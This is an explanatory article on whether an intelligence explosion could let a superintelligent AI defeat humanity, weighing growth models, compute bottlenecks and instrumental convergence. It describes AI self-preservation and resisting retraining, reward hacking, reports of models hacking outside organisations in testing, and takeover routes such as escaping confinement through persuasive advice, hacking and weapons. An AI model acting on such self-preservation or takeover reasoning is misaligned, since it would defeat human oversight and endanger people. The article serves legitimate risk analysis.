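# Loss of control after an intelligence explosion: the argument that a superintelligent AI could defeat humanity, and the evidence for and against it

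## The argument that humans could be quickly outmatched

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn help more, so that AI capability grows at an accelerating rate. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. The fear is that it would produce superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. For more than sixty years, writers have argued that such an AI could escape human control and that people might have very little time to respond.

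Superintelligence is still hypothetical, as CBS News notes in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. But according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), some version of the loop in which AI improves AI already runs, since AI companies report that AI speeds up their own research. Such a loop need not lead to an explosion. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies "recursive self-improvement" even to cases where humans still do almost all the work and the gains soon fizzle out. An explosion driven by software would need a loop strong enough to keep accelerating without more computing power or researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, judge that the productivity gains so far fall short of that threshold but are probably approaching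 it. The paper's twenty-two authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Models, scores, agents and compute

The AI systems in this argument are models, which are very large sets of numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers use a procedure to set these numbers rather than writing them by hand. They choose how to score the model's outputs, and the procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers towards whatever scored higher. At first the score usually measures how well the model predicts the next word of human text. Later the model attempts tasks, such as writing a proof or a computer program, and the procedure strengthens whatever led to success.

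The result of training therefore depends on the score, and only indirectly on what the developers intended when they chose it. If a program passes its tests by tampering with them, the score still rises. Researchers call this reward hacking. Misalignment is the broader term for any mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. A system "pursues" a result, whether or not it is conscious, if its actions tend towards that result and it takes another route when one fails.

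An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take many steps toward a goal. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent asked to fix a program can read the files, change them, run the result, look at what went wrong and try again, for hours.

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train, run and experiment with models. Training a model takes 100 to 1,000 times more compute than running it, according to *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), written for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. A company that has just trained a model therefore owns the hardware to run a great many copies of it. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at research, one leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers at today's running costs, compared with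 the thousands such companies now employ.

### From Good to Bostrom

In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1959) told an IBM audience that a sufficiently good machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then occur. He said this might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

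Good's later and more famous paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though many writers date it to 1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote in the paper's first sentence that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. But he attached the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and much of the later dispute is about that condition. Good's inference shows that a better designer could build something better still, but not how much better or how soon, and each generation might bring a smaller gain than the last.

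In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that Good had missed a disturbing implication, which was that such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University, wrote the paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. If the forecast failed, he wrote, hardware progress would level off, and machines would become very powerful but nothing would ever "wake up".

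The debate's terms for speed come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A takeoff is AI's progress from roughly human ability to far beyond it. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. He did not rule out a slow takeoff but thought a fast or moderate one likely, mainly because at some point the AI would begin to do most of the work of improving itself. He called this point the crossover.

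The summary's writer was not persuaded. Effort on promising technologies rises all the time, but that is far from a project supplying most of its own inputs. If Google makes its search 10 per cent faster and its staff spend half a per cent of their hours searching, the company saves 0.05 per cent of its working time, so the feedback is tiny. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls a leap from subhuman to superhuman in hours or days absurd, because scientific and engineering projects do not work on such timescales. That objection has force against Bostrom's fast takeoff, but much less against current versions of the argument, most of which describe a takeoff over months.

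### The five claims

Taken apart, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI that improves AI could become superintelligent quickly.
2. Such an AI may pursue goals that conflict with people's.
3. Connected machines and persuadable people would let it act on the physical world.
4. Its advantages would be enough to win.
5. People would notice, or react, too late.

The case for rapid self-improvement rests mainly on software. A better chip takes years to reach production and data centres, whereas a better model can be used to develop its successor almost immediately. *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that there is nothing special about the human level that would make progress stop there. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and the program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from scratch and could beat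 any human player after three days. However, Go is well suited to rapid learning because its rules are fixed and every game ends with a clear result. Some AI research shares these features, but few other tasks do. Chan and colleagues, who take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, list four things that could slow it: ideas get harder to find, experiments need compute and data, some tasks resist automation, and some processes, such as long training runs, take time.

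An AI's goals could conflict with ours without any malice on its part. Hastings-Woodhouse imagines an AI that lowers global temperatures to save energy on cooling its computers, with catastrophic results for humanity, although its goal had nothing to do with people. People may also get in an AI's way more directly. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports on a talk by Hinton, who expects AI systems to develop subgoals of gaining power and preserving themselves, which could lead them to treat humans as obstacles. This reflects a more general thesis, instrumental convergence, that very different final goals give reasons for the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Someone who can switch an AI off could prevent it from finishing almost any task. Writers who call an AI "hostile" are usually describing how its actions affect people, and need not be attributing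 any feeling to it.

Vinge already pictured networks reaching into the physical world through "ubiquitous embedded systems", the small computers inside ordinary devices. He doubted that locking the AI away would help. He compared it to a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly, and argued that over years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. The thought experiment assumes that the jailers keep asking for advice and acting on it, which is plausible if people buy the AI for its advice.

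Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, supports the claim that the AI would win by pointing to hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. Paul Christiano helped invent a standard method of training chatbots from human feedback and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. A lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others is called a decisive strategic advantage. An obvious objection is that the cleverest people in history have seldom been the most powerful. Hastings-Woodhouse replies that differences between people may be tiny compared with the gap between people and a superintelligence, and that thousands or millions of copies of the AI would be at work. This reply depends on the gap being as large as she supposes.

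People may react too late partly because they are taken by surprise. Vinge thought the decisive event would be unexpected, "perhaps even to the researchers involved", and Bostrom wrote that in a fast takeoff "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost" (quoted in reading notes on *Superintelligence*, 2020). People can also be slow to respond to a danger they see clearly. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, ship and inject a vaccine. Ord adds that if each new model is a large jump from the last, society never gets to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

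### Two meanings of "exponential"

People in this debate use "exponential" for two patterns of growth that have different consequences. Growth is exponential when the doubling time stays constant. If an AI's ability on some measure doubles every year, it will be four times as high after two years and about a thousand times as high after ten.

Growth is faster than exponential when the doubling time shrinks. Suppose the first doubling takes twelve months, the next six, the next three, and so on. The total time never exceeds 24 months. A thousandfold gain arrives about 17 hours before the end of the second year, and at the end of that year the curve mathematically reaches infinity. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this of a real quantity; some limit would flatten the curve first, perhaps after an enormous rise. He also shows that growth can outpace every exponential without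 reaching infinity in a finite time. Vinge's "exponential runaway" was faster than exponential despite its name, because each step came on a shorter timescale than the one before.

Steep exponential growth can leave institutions behind even without an intelligence explosion. With a constant doubling time of four months, the gain is eightfold in one year and more than five-hundredfold in three. Steep growth alone is therefore not evidence of an explosion.

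Definitions of the explosion differ in a similar way. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) defined it by its endpoint, as a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. Chan and colleagues define it by pace, as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. A burst of progress could meet the second definition but stop well short of superintelligence.

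### What the conclusion needs, and what a slow takeoff changes

The argument that an AI could defeat humanity requires that the AI's goals conflict with human goals, that it can act on the world, and that its advantages are large enough to win. It also requires some reason why people would not stop the AI in time. Without a conflict of goals, a superintelligence would be a tool, and the danger would come from whoever controls it. AI must become capable enough at some point, but it need not do so quickly, though speed matters because it leaves people less time to respond.

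A slow takeoff would weaken the argument. Developers could find misaligned systems while these were still weak, governments could legislate at something like their usual pace, and rival developers would have comparable AI, so no single system would be far ahead. But AI's goals could still conflict with those of humans, and AI would still have the means to act on them. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that smarter-than-human AI could threaten human existence with or without rapid self-improvement. A long warning also doesn't guarantee a response. Vinge thought each advance had such great competitive value that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. Chan and colleagues observe that as people hand over AI research, they lose the opportunities and expertise to catch its faults, and that could happen over ten years as easily as over ten weeks.

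The conclusion requires all five claims to be true, so it deserves less confidence than any one of them. Someone who gives each claim an 80 per cent chance, supposing the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion about a one in three chance. If each chance is 50 per cent instead, the result is about 3 per cent. But a more capable AI has more ways to act, win and avoid notice, so someone who accepts a very strong version of the first claim will find the last three easier to accept. This may be why people who agree on the outline of the argument can disagree so widely about the danger. MIRI regards human extinction as the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like current methods, while Chan and colleagues consider loss of control a possibility serious enough to prepare for.

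### Four outcomes

"Losing control of AI" can mean at least four things, and evidence for the mildest is not automatically evidence for the rest.

In a local loss of control, particular AI agents temporarily act outside their permissions. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) explains "going rogue" in this sense, as acting beyond the assigned task, and reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into outside organisations during testing. Loss of control, without "local", means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. The same article cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that current systems show early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that could enable such a loss of control. The two findings are consistent because a developer can lose control of some agents and then regain it.

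Christiano defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems that pursue goals control what happens on Earth, as humans do now. Anyone who wanted to stop them, even a president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

Permanent disempowerment means that people live on but can never again decide their own future. It could result from a takeover or from a long series of voluntary decisions to let machines run things. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports a post in which Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, rejected a "handover" of society to AI, which would mean people giving up control voluntarily.

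The claim that an AI takeover would cause human extinction needs further argument. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon afterwards, and he thinks the end of human self-determination would be terrible even if they did not. Vinge listed physical extinction as one possibility but doubted that it was the most frightening. He thought that a world run by superhuman minds might still have plenty of jobs for minds of about human ability, some of them involving only signal processing.

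## Mathematical models of AI that improves AI

The first of the five claims, that AI which improves AI could become superintelligent quickly, is the one that researchers have turned into mathematics. Most of their models start from one equation. Let A be a measure of how good AI systems are, and let dA/dt be the speed at which A is rising. Then

> dA/dt = k × A^r

where the constant k sets the overall pace, and the returns exponent, r, determines how the pace changes as the AI gets better.

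Speed here means the amount A increases per year, not the percentage. When r is 1, doubling A also doubles the speed, so A grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. When r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed, so each doubling takes longer than the last. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last.

The change in doubling time is easy to work out. Going from 2 to 4 is twice as far as going from 1 to 2, and A is now rising 2^r times as fast, so the second doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the first. The same holds for every later pair. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months:

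| r | Each doubling time, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 42 months | 242 months |
| 1 | the same | 12 months | 120 months |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 3.4 months | 70 months |

Ten doublings make A about a thousand times larger. Raising the exponent r from 0.8 to 1.2 cuts the time they take from twenty years to less than six. At r = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than 93 months, at which point A would be infinite. In the earlier example, where the doubling time fell from twelve months to six to three, r was 2.

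### Where the exponent comes from

The exponent has a derivation. It comes from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, long before anyone applied it to AI:

> dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each researcher is. The other two symbols represent two familiar problems in research.

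The first problem is duplicated effort, represented by λ. Two teams working at the same time will sometimes have the same idea, and large groups spend time coordinating. Twice as many researchers would make twice as much progress if λ were 1, but only about 1.5 times as much if λ is 0.6. The second problem, represented by β, is that ideas get harder to find, because people find the easy ones first. If β is 0.4, then each time the technology doubles, the percentage rate at which the same researchers improve it falls by about a quarter.

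With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so the percentage rate of progress gradually falls. Real industries have sustained progress by hiring more researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of fields from agriculture to semiconductors in which steady growth has needed ever more research effort.

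AI changes the calculation because better software also means more researchers. If AI systems do the research, the amount of research labour is the compute available multiplied by the efficiency with which the software uses it, or L = C × A. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting C × A in place of L gives

> dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

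If compute stays constant, this is the equation at the start of the section, with r = 1 + λ − β. Progress therefore accelerates whenever λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.2, as in the bottom row of the table. Each doubling of efficiency then adds just enough AI labour to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

The derivation begins when AI already does all the research, so it doesn't describe the earlier years of partial automation. The variable A now measures efficiency rather than intelligence. Ord describes the result as a "labour explosion", with more and more AI researchers of the same ability. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on making itself cleverer.

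### Estimates, and how little they settle

Researchers can seldom estimate λ and β separately from historical data. They can measure the returns ratio, which is the number of times software efficiency doubled for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In Jones's model, this ratio is λ divided by β. Confusingly, several papers also call it r. The ratio exceeds 1 exactly when the exponent does, but the two otherwise differ, and a ratio of 1.2 can mean a much gentler acceleration than an exponent of 1.2.

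Much of the later work relies on an estimate by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. In their 2024 survey of ways to measure the production of ideas, they put the ratio at about 1.4 for computer vision, software that recognises images. This figure covers one branch of AI in a period when humans did the research. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) concludes from evidence of this kind that the feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns, even without additional chips.

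Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to adjust the ratio of 1.4 to the relevant situation, in which AI has taken over the research and the supply of chips stays fixed. They double the ratio to 2.8 because more efficient training yields more capable models as well as cheaper ones. Improvements added after the main training run, such as better prompting, raise it to 4. The other three adjustments lower it. Researchers would no longer have a growing supply of compute for experiments, which reduces the ratio to 3. They would also no longer find the easy ideas that become available with each larger scale of hardware, which reduces it to 1.7. Returns should also worsen as software approaches its limits, which reduces it to 1.2.

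Each of those five adjustments is larger than the difference between 1.2 and 1. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge this and give a range for the ratio of 0.4 to 3.6. They also report a chance of about 60 per cent that progress would at first accelerate, but that figure is still a guess, because it follows almost directly from the range. If all values between 0.4 and 3.6 are equally likely on a logarithmic scale, 58 per cent of the probability lies above 1.

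Under their assumptions about λ and β, the median ratio of 1.2 corresponds to an exponent of only about 1.05. In the earlier example, with a first doubling of 12 months, ten doublings would take about 103 months, which is much closer to plain exponential growth than to the bottom row of the table.

Davidson and Houlden still expect an explosion, mainly because progress would speed up before the feedback begins. They imagine AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Based on surveys of researchers, thought experiments and a simple economic model, they suppose that this would immediately make software progress between 2 and 32 times faster, with a median of 8. In about 60 per cent of their simulations of what follows, more than three years of AI progress happen within one year, and in about 20 per cent, more than ten years do. Three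 years is about how long it took to get from GPT-2, a model that wrote passable paragraphs, to ChatGPT.

With every parameter at its median, the feedback shortens the doubling time by only about a seventh before the ratio falls below 1 and progress starts to slow. Most of the speed in that case comes from the first jump. The most dramatic cases also require a high ratio and software that is still very far from its limits.

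Those limits are the weakest part of the model. Davidson and Houlden suppose that software could become between a million and ten thousand trillion times more efficient after AI takes over the research. They base this range on a comparison of AI training with human learning, and on a guess about how far the brain falls short of the best possible learner. One of them called these estimates "especially speculative" in the discussion under *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* on the forum LessWrong. He accepted that a much wider range would be fair, and that it would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. The model's conclusion may therefore be moderate partly because the range is narrow.

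Software is only one of several feedback loops. AI that earns money pays for more chips, and those chips help to train better AI. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues worked out the general case in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). A single exponent can't describe several quantities that feed one another. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, the 2026 paper instead lists how strongly each quantity speeds up the growth of every other, and from that list computes the dominant eigenvalue, a number that measures the strength of the whole network. Growth accelerates by itself if this number is above 1, which can happen even when each loop would die out alone.

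### Rounds take time

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, as if an AI became slightly better every second and immediately used the gain. Real improvement happens in steps. A developer trains a model and uses it for research, and the results feed back only when the next model is ready. In an August 2026 paper, Ord calls the length of one full round the "generation time" and shows that it determines whether growth can ever become vertical.

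If the exponent is 2, A starts at 2, k is 1 and time is measured in years, then A reaches infinity after six months in the continuous equation. If A instead increases by its own square once a year, it goes from 2 to 6, then to 42, then to 1,806, and after four years it is above three million. But A remains finite after any number of years, because a finite number of finite steps can't add up to infinity.

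The curve can become vertical only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, which requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough. If each round takes half as long as the one before, the total time is finite. But if the rounds take 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on (12 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4), the total grows without limit, even though each round is shorter than the last.

Ord takes his example of the second kind from Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, who published it in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers take over making them faster. After the first doubling, the researchers also work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … sums to 4, so infinitely many doublings would take only four years. Ord lists the obstacles: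 faster chips have needed ever more labour and capital, physics sets limits, and a new generation of chips takes time to manufacture.

The size of the gain in each round hardly affects whether the curve becomes vertical. Adding the same fixed amount to A each time is sufficient if the rounds get shorter fast enough, but no finite gain per round is sufficient if they get shorter too slowly.

Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but this changes only a small part of what makes AI good at research, and the gains would soon run out without changes elsewhere. Redesigning the main training run takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades.

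The danger of an intelligence explosion does not depend on growth becoming infinite. Suppose that no round in Solomonoff's example can be shorter than one month. The first five rounds take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. After that, the computers double in speed every month, or about four thousand times a year. Growth never reaches a mathematical singularity, but people would find it no easier to cope with. Ord expects roughly this pattern. Growth would start at the pace of human research, speed up as generation times fall, settle into a much faster exponential at machine speed, and finally plateau. He adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up, without further acceleration, would bring a decade of progress every year.

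His result also means that no stretch of data can show whether the curve will become vertical unless we make assumptions about the rest of the process. If AI improved by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, the simple equation would imply an r above 1 and a curve that eventually becomes vertical. Yet the same pattern could continue indefinitely without the curve ever becoming vertical. Ord suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their generation times.

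### Compute and experiments

The derivation of r assumed that more AI labour brings more progress even if the number of chips stays the same. A critic can reply that researchers have to test ideas about AI by training models and comparing the results, which uses compute no matter how clever the researchers are. Epoch AI estimates, as cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to the final training of models. If labour becomes a thousand times more plentiful but compute doesn't, most of the new researchers might spend their time waiting for chips.

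How much limited compute would slow software progress depends on how far AI labour can replace it. At one extreme, extra labour is useless without more compute, just as an extra driver is useless once every lorry has one. At the other, enough thinking could replace almost any experiment. Davidson and Houlden choose a middle case, in which extra labour always helps, but by less and less. In their model, a 900-fold increase in AI labour makes software progress only about 15 times faster because of the compute bottleneck.

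In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used prices to test whether research labour can replace compute. If companies shift heavily towards compute when it becomes cheap relative to researchers' pay, one must be a good replacement for the other. If they keep the mix about the same, they probably need both. The result depended on how Whitfill and Wu defined compute. Labour appeared able to replace it when they counted all research compute, but not when they allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with seven others, calls these findings inconclusive.

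Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, studied the same bottleneck by simulating an agent that looks for improvements by testing one hypothesis after another. Greater intelligence makes the agent more likely to pick a good hypothesis, but every test takes the same time whoever runs it. This limits how much faster a more intelligent agent can be. If one agent spots the best available hypothesis 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, the first can be at most nine times as fast, however hard the problem. Slow tests also set a minimum total time. Even an agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time when tests were as slow as physical experiments, compared with 9.4 when they were as fast as digital ones.

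The ceiling follows from the assumption that intelligence can't shorten a test. But a good researcher often gets an answer from a smaller experiment or notices that an experiment is unnecessary, and the AI in these scenarios is supposed to be very good at this. Luuk also accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital work. AI research is mostly digital, although its largest experiments are slow.

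Those who expect an explosion rely on such workarounds. Eth and Davidson believe that AI could find ways around two obstacles: the cost of experiments and the months it takes to train a model from scratch. Davidson and Houlden tested the second in their model by requiring each training run to take half as long whenever the pace of progress doubled, so that AI had to use some of its improvements to speed up training instead of making models better. This hardly changed their results. AI researchers consulted for the scenario *AI 2027* guessed that with a tenth of their compute for experiments, they would progress about 40 per cent more slowly. That would make compute a much weaker constraint than the lorries suggest, though it is a guess about a situation nobody in a leading company has had to face.

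A less familiar form of the objection is that improvements in algorithms may themselves depend on more compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that past gains in AI algorithms have mostly helped very large models and done much less for small ones. If so, part of the progress credited to better algorithms also required growth in compute, and a software-only explosion would stall until more chips arrived. Cunningham and colleagues regard the finding as solid but suggest that it arose because companies were building ever larger models and so looked for algorithms that suited them. Researchers who knew their compute was fixed might look for different algorithms, though they might not find them.

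### Thorstad's case, and the argument from the record

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad questions the idea of sustained acceleration. He considers the hypothesis an extraordinary claim, because very few things grow at an increasing rate for long, and he thinks its defenders owe correspondingly strong evidence. He also gives reasons to expect that acceleration would not last. Good ideas become harder to find, computers run into physical limits, and when most parts of a process speed up, the slowest part soon limits the whole. He also argues that decades of exponential growth in computing power have produced only roughly linear improvements in what computers can do.

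The models already include the first of these reasons, since β represents ideas getting harder to find. Thorstad is right that this is enough to defeat Good's original inference, in which the ability to design a better machine led "unquestionably" to an explosion. But once AI supplies the labour, an explosion depends on whether λ is larger than β. Knowing that research generally gets harder doesn't settle this, and some of the available estimates put λ above β while others put it below.

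Whether improvement looks linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen roughly in a straight line for decades. The rating system is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a player of fixed strength have grown exponentially over the same period. Neither scale is more correct than the other, so the shape of the curve is neither a reason to doubt acceleration nor proof of it.

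Thorstad's demand for evidence is harder to meet. He wants reasons to believe that growth would accelerate for long enough to leave human intelligence far behind, and a ratio of 1.2 with a range from 0.4 to 3.6 is weak support for that. Defenders can reasonably reply that the acceleration need not last as long as he supposes. Davidson and Houlden build a slowdown into their model and still find that several years of progress could happen in one. AI that matched expert researchers at the start of that year would be well above them by the end, even if the acceleration had stopped by then. The danger would depend on how much a few years of progress add to AI's abilities at that level, which the model does not estimate.

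El Louadi (2025) argues similarly in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that no AI system had shown sustained self-improvement by November 2025, and that each gain was costing more. Annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion over about five years, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit, regardless of how ability is changing.

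El Louadi also presents a smooth curve of AI progress since 2012 as evidence that no loop has started. But El Louadi calculated the curve from the growth of compute and a known relation between compute and performance, rather than from measured progress. Faster improvement in algorithms wouldn't change the curve, so its smoothness isn't evidence against a loop that works through algorithms. El Louadi's observation that humans still made the main decisions in AI research in 2025 is fair, but it shows that the loop was weak then, which hardly anyone disputes.

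### Whether the loop sustains itself now

Cunningham and colleagues study how strong the loop is now by asking whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score.

Data from Epoch AI suggest that a model needs about 15 per cent more effective computing power, from either better algorithms or more chips, to score one point higher on the index. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency rises in proportion to effort. Gaining a point through better algorithms therefore takes about 15 per cent more research effort. If a model that is one point better makes research at least 15 per cent more productive, the loop of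 AI improving AI sustains itself. Otherwise, it fades without outside help.

Their rough estimate of the actual contribution is 9 per cent. In a 2026 survey, engineers at Anthropic reported that the company's Claude models made them four times as productive. Early in 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, the effect was not clearly different from zero. The newest Claude model in the comparison scores 16 points above the one released with that agent, so a fourfold gain works out to 9 per cent a point. A contribution of 15 per cent would have required about an elevenfold gain.

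Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Cunningham works at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. In a wider survey of technical workers, METR found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even the top of that range would lower the contribution to about 4 per cent a point. On this evidence, the loop falls well short of sustaining itself.

The threshold is no more certain than the estimate, though. The threefold growth in efficiency comes from a 2024 study that covered only the main training run. A newer estimate by Anson Ho, which covers everything that developers do to improve a model, is tenfold a year. If that figure replaced the older one and nothing else changed, each point would have to contribute only about 7 per cent, and the estimate of 9 per cent would be above the threshold. But research effort has probably also grown faster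 than the calculation assumes, which pushes the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

An average over 16 points also hides any change along the way, and Cunningham and colleagues believe that each point is worth more than the last. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They do not rule out that the loop could become self-sustaining in the near future. The finding is best treated as a rough first estimate that the loop is below the self-sustaining threshold, but not far enough below it to be reassuring.

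Crossing the line would not guarantee a long explosion either. If AI is much better at some parts of research than at others, progress can come in a spurt. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive processes, and AI can improve only one of them. The total cost can't fall by more than half, because the other process still has to run. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster, and least with designing fundamentally new kinds of model.

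The AI's abilities could be uneven in the same way. A loop could make AI superb at improving algorithms, and at mathematics and programming, while doing much less for management, persuasion or military planning, where no quick test shows whether an answer was right. Ord makes a similar point about efficiency, arguing that even with unlimited compute, today's kinds of AI might not succeed at work whose quality is hard to score. This matters a great deal for the argument that an AI could defeat humanity, because winning a conflict would take many of the abilities that are hard to test. But narrow progress can spill over into other abilities. Cunningham and colleagues mention the possibility that a system working to improve its benchmark scores would discover how to learn new tasks from very few examples, which would help with nearly everything.

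### Doublings of the world economy

Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* defines slow takeoff in terms of world output, the value of everything the world's economy produces in a year, which avoids having to measure intelligence. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. If the one-year doubling comes first, takeoff is fast.

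A "slow" takeoff in this sense would still be much faster than recent economic growth. At about 3 per cent a year, world output takes more than twenty years to double. Doubling in four years would need growth of about 19 per cent a year, faster than any large economy has sustained for long. Christiano thought a slow takeoff was more likely than a fast one because before anyone builds an extraordinarily capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, and people will already be using it to make money. A slow takeoff therefore brings faster change in the years before superintelligence than a fast one does, and Christiano's term does not imply that there would be plenty of time.

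The models of software progress show how his condition could fail. Davidson and Houlden describe a burst of improvement inside one company, using chips it already has. It might last less than a year and barely affect world output until it was over, because factories, hospitals and governments take time to adopt new technology. The economy might then double in a single year with no four-year doubling before it. Bottlenecks make this less likely. If AI research can't advance far without more chips, developers have to sell their existing AI to pay for them, and the wider economy grows in the meantime. Political resistance can also slow development. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

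On the gradual path, the main feedback loops run through money, chips and eventually robots and factories, and they are slower than the software loop. Each round takes long enough for people outside the companies to see the effects of the last one. If economic output doubled in four years, the national accounts of every large country would show it. The first signs of a software explosion would be in figures that AI companies mostly keep private, such as how long a training run takes and how much of their compute goes to AI doing research. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on the second of these.

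## Why an AI's goals could bring it into conflict with people

The growth models describe how capable AI might become, but not what it would do with its abilities. In his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, which says that an agent of any intelligence could have any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. He therefore argued against relying on the common hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see for itself that harming people is wrong. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the example of an AI that, however intelligent it is, wants only to make paperclips or to reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron.

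The thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't show that an AI's goals would be strange. Gallow thinks it is a fair objection that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless alternatives, but he sets this aside for the sake of argument.

The threat to people comes from the second half of the classical argument, instrumental convergence, which holds that certain means serve almost any final goal. Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and then Bostrom counted survival, resources, self-improvement and keeping one's goals from changing among these means. An AI whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible could use the materials and electricity that people consume, because more computers would mean more digits.

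An AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi also has a reason to resist retraining, because it would calculate fewer digits if it were retrained to count stars. Such resistance would matter because developers correct models by retraining them. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) disputes that the AI has this reason, arguing that an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to do what its goals require. But even if rationality permits an AI to let its goals change, the AI may still protect them.

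### Why most goals favour staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) turns part of this argument into a theorem. In the paper, an agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a number for how well it serves the agent's goal. A plan is optimal if no other plan would collect more reward.

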